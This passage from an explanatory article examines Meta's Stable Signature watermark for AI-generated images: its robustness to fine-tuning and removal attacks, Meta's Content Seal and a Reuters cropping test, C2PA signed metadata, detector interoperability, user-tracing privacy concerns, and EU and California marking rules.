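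With 64 bits, a false positive rate of one in a million requires 51 matching bits, or about 80%. Only the gently trained diffusion model stayed above that threshold on average. The test imitated ordinary customization, not an attack, so users could remove the watermark by accident.

Customizing the main network doesn't affect a mark in the decoder, so Rebuffi and colleagues recommend the decoder when a mark must withstand fine-tuning. But they retrained only marked main networks, not a marked decoder, so their results don't show whether DistSeal would survive the Duke attack. They acknowledge that removing the mark is still possible.

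Adding a second watermark for extra protection can weaken the first. When Rebuffi and colleagues added various post-hoc watermarks to images from the diffusion model whose decoder was already watermarked, the original mark's bit accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on average, and by about 23 after the combined edits. In the autoregressive model, the average loss was under two points.

Two other methods mark the main network of a diffusion model. AquaLoRA (2024) adds the mark through LoRA training. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that DistSeal hides its mark better because, unlike AquaLoRA, it adapts the mark to each picture. SleeperMark makes the mark appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. This could help a developer prove that someone has copied a model, but it wouldn't label pictures made with ordinary prompts. In tests by Cao and colleagues, SleeperMark kept almost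 100% bit accuracy after the plain diffusion attack that erased Stable Signature, but MarkNull reduced the accuracy to 43%.

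## Its part in the debate over labelling AI images

When Meta announced Stable Signature in October 2023, the AI industry had no common standard for labelling generated images. Meta offered the method for open-source generators, whose users could remove the older watermark by deleting the line of code that added it. Meta also claimed that the new watermark would probably remain and lead back to the model "no matter how a person transforms an image".

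The research behind the announcement did not support such a broad promise. Fernandez and colleagues had already found one way to erase the mark, and the Duke team found another seven months later. The promise is better supported for cropping, compression and colour changes, the edits Meta gave as examples.

### Meta's own products

In October 2023, Meta said only that it was exploring Stable Signature for its own models. Two months later, in *What's New Across Our AI Experiences* (2023), it announced an invisible watermark for Imagine, its image generation service. Meta said that a deep learning model applies the watermark and a corresponding model detects it, but did not name the method. That description fits a separate watermarking network better than a retrained decoder, but it is too brief to establish which Meta used.

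Meta named Stable Signature in a February 2024 post about labelling AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It said the method was still in development and could be valuable for open-source models. Meta does not appear to have said since then that any product uses the method, and there seems to be no documented case of a generator released for general use that includes the watermark.

The labels that people see on Meta's platforms depend on other signals. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company began labelling posts in May 2024 if it detected industry-standard AI indicators or if the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Over 29 days that October, Instagram users saw these "AI info" labels more than a trillion times. Very few looked beyond the label; users clicked or otherwise acted on the labels about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. The public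 learns of an invisible watermark only if a platform reads it and shows such a label.

Stable Signature is now part of Meta Seal, a collection of open-source watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text. Meta lists it with DistSeal and WMAR, a watermark for autoregressive image generators. The collection also includes tools that add watermarks to existing content, watermarks for training data, and WMForger, which forges watermarks to help researchers find weaknesses.

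By January 2026, Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta were calling post-hoc watermarking the industry's "method of choice". They credited its flexibility, since one tool can mark pictures from any model. An in-model watermark also loses its main advantage on a company's own service, where users can't skip the marking step anyway.

*Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta watermarking filter that engineers can add to existing video-processing software. The company uses invisible watermarks to detect AI-generated videos, and also to identify who posted a video first and what device recorded it. The filter can mark camera footage, which Stable Signature could not do because such footage never passes through a generator's decoder.

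The filter takes extra computing, but Meta got its total processing time on ordinary processors to within 5% of that on GPUs. Marked videos at first needed about 20% more data for the same quality, until Meta found a way to mark only selected frames. Its engineers also noticed visible flaws that standard quality scores didn't reflect, so they had to rely on people inspecting the videos.

None of this helps with a model that people download. Rebuffi and colleagues write that post-hoc marks give "weak to no security" there, citing the same reason Meta gave in 2023.

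### Content Seal and the Reuters test

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator whose pictures carry an invisible watermark called Content Seal. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta claimed the mark stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Meta also previewed a web tool that checks pictures for the mark.

Meta did not mention Stable Signature at the launch, and Content Seal may work quite differently. Meta told Engadget, for the article *Meta built an AI detection tool*, that Muse Image's version is proprietary, although the company had released open-source versions of the technology before.

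Three days after the launch, the news agency Reuters published a test of the tool in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026). Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, and the tool recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, the tool failed to verify 55% of them.

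Some later coverage reversed this figure. Yildirim (2026) wrote in Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* that the tool identified only 55% of the cropped pictures, shortly after writing that it had missed more than half. Reuters clearly reported that the tool missed 55%, which means it missed 22 of the 40 pictures and recognised 18. With so few pictures, the true miss rate for crops like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

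Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. However, keeping a third to a half of a picture is not an especially heavy crop. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues cropped pictures to a tenth of their area and still detected the watermark in 84% of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the detection rate depends on how many false alarms are accepted, and Reuters did not report a false alarm rate.

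Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from catching none. The tool fell far short of that on cropped pictures. If it misses 55% of them, a negative result on one reduces the odds that Muse Image made it by a little less than half, yet Meta tells users that a negative result means its app or website is unlikely to have processed the picture. Engadget also found that the tool failed to recognise pictures from Meta's earlier models.

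Meta was still offering the tool in October, when Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?* explained to readers how to use it.

### Signed metadata and marks in the pixels

The main alternative to a watermark is signed metadata, a record attached to the image file. A cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the standard, and a C2PA record can include the tool that made a file, the date and any later changes.

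Such a record holds much more than Stable Signature's 48 bits, which have room for little more than an identifier that Alice can look up on a list. But the record is stored in the file's metadata rather than in the image itself, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* says the company uses both C2PA and SynthID, Google's watermark, because the watermark can survive when the metadata is lost, while the metadata provides more detail.

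Stable Signature's mark is easier to forge than a C2PA record. A forger needs only a marked copy of the model, whereas forging a C2PA record requires the issuer's private signing key.

Signed metadata is less secure when a model runs on the user's own computer, because the signing software needs the private key, and the user may be able to extract it and sign anything. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) relaxes its rules on protecting keys for systems that run locally for this reason. Stable Signature puts no such secret on the user's computer, because the model's provider keeps the extractor.

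Neither kind of mark shows how much of a picture AI made. A positive result for Content Seal means that Meta AI generated or edited the picture. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the note the company attaches to files from its model Claude means only that Claude may have made or processed the file. A real photograph whose background was retouched with AI could therefore get the same label as a fully generated image.

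### One detector or many

Content Seal isn't compatible with SynthID or C2PA, Engadget reports. A newspaper with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try one company's detector after another. Some companies have begun to share tools. OpenAI, for example, has adopted SynthID, and Google's assistant Gemini can check pictures for both SynthID and C2PA records, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site.

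Stable Signature is awkward to share because its extractor has to stay private. The EU code gives companies that sign it until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies can use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the picture that names the detector to use, run a shared detector together, or propose an equally effective alternative. The standard interface would probably suit Stable Signature best, since each developer could keep its extractor on its own servers.

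Checking every picture with many detectors would also produce more false alarms. If 20 companies each accept one false alarm in a million, about 20 in a million genuine pictures would set off at least one detector. On a platform with 1 billion daily uploads, that is about 20,000 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 for a single detector. A signpost would avoid most of them by indicating which detector to run.

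Public access to detectors also conflicts with protecting the watermark. Engadget's reporter reached the daily limit on Meta's tool after checking a handful of pictures. The code, which Meta has signed, requires companies to give journalists, fact-checkers and researchers free access with no limit on the number of requests. Unlimited requests would also help an attacker who keeps altering a picture until the detector no longer recognises it. The code requires cybersecurity protections where uncontrolled access could endanger the watermark, but leaves companies to decide how to distinguish attackers from fact-checkers who make many requests.

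### Tracing users

In its 2023 announcement, Meta wrote that a signature might identify a model version, a company or a user. Tracing users could help a developer find someone who publishes fake nude pictures of real people, and might deter others from doing the same. But the signature would also be in every lawful picture a user makes, including a cartoon that mocks a government and that the user has good reason to publish anonymously.

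A signature can threaten a user's privacy even when it isn't linked to their name. Two images with the same signature probably came from the same copy of the model, so anyone with the extractor can connect a person's anonymous accounts. If one of those accounts is later linked to a name, the others are too.

Labelling AI images doesn't require a separate signature for each user, because every copy of a model can carry the same one. The code encourages companies to record the system, its provider and the time in a picture's metadata, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to offer a public detection tool, and bars that tool from revealing provenance data that could identify a user. These rules limit what the public can learn from a picture, but they would not by themselves stop a developer from keeping a private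 list of users' signatures, although data protection law might.

People who check pictures also need privacy, since they may have to upload a confidential photograph to a company's server. The code requires the company to delete the photograph immediately after the check. The company may use it only for detection, with limited exceptions such as preventing abuse and making improvements the user has agreed to.

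### Who must mark a downloaded model's pictures

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 50.

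The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The separate duty to label deepfakes, which applies to people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, still took effect in August.

Article 50(2) applies to systems, while an open-weight release may consist of a model alone. If a developer publishes unmarked weights and a start-up builds an app with them, the start-up is the provider of the system and has to mark the app's pictures, which it can do with a post-hoc tool. If a hobbyist runs the same weights at home, no company handles the pictures, so none can mark them. A signature in the decoder would help the start-up comply and would also mark the hobbyist's pictures, unless the hobbyist removed it.

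According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code, published in December 2025, proposed a similar approach, in which open-weight models would carry marks encoded in their weights during training. The final code, published on 10 June 2026, only encourages model developers to build in a watermark, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

AI system providers that sign the code have firmer obligations. They must generally mark pictures that can spread online with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, which may be added after generation or built into the model. Passive detection is an optional addition because the drafters judged it too immature to meet the law's requirements.

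Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the authorities that its own measures are adequate. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section on marking. They included Meta, Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image generators. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, was not on the list.

California's law requires providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in each picture the systems generate. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the disclosure working. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added a rule for websites that offer model weights for download. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system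 that omits the required disclosures.

This rule gives open-weight developers a reason to build marks into their models, but Stable Signature alone would be a poor fit for the disclosure. The disclosure must give, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. A fixed signature could point to the provider and the version, but not to the time or unique identifier, which differ for each image.
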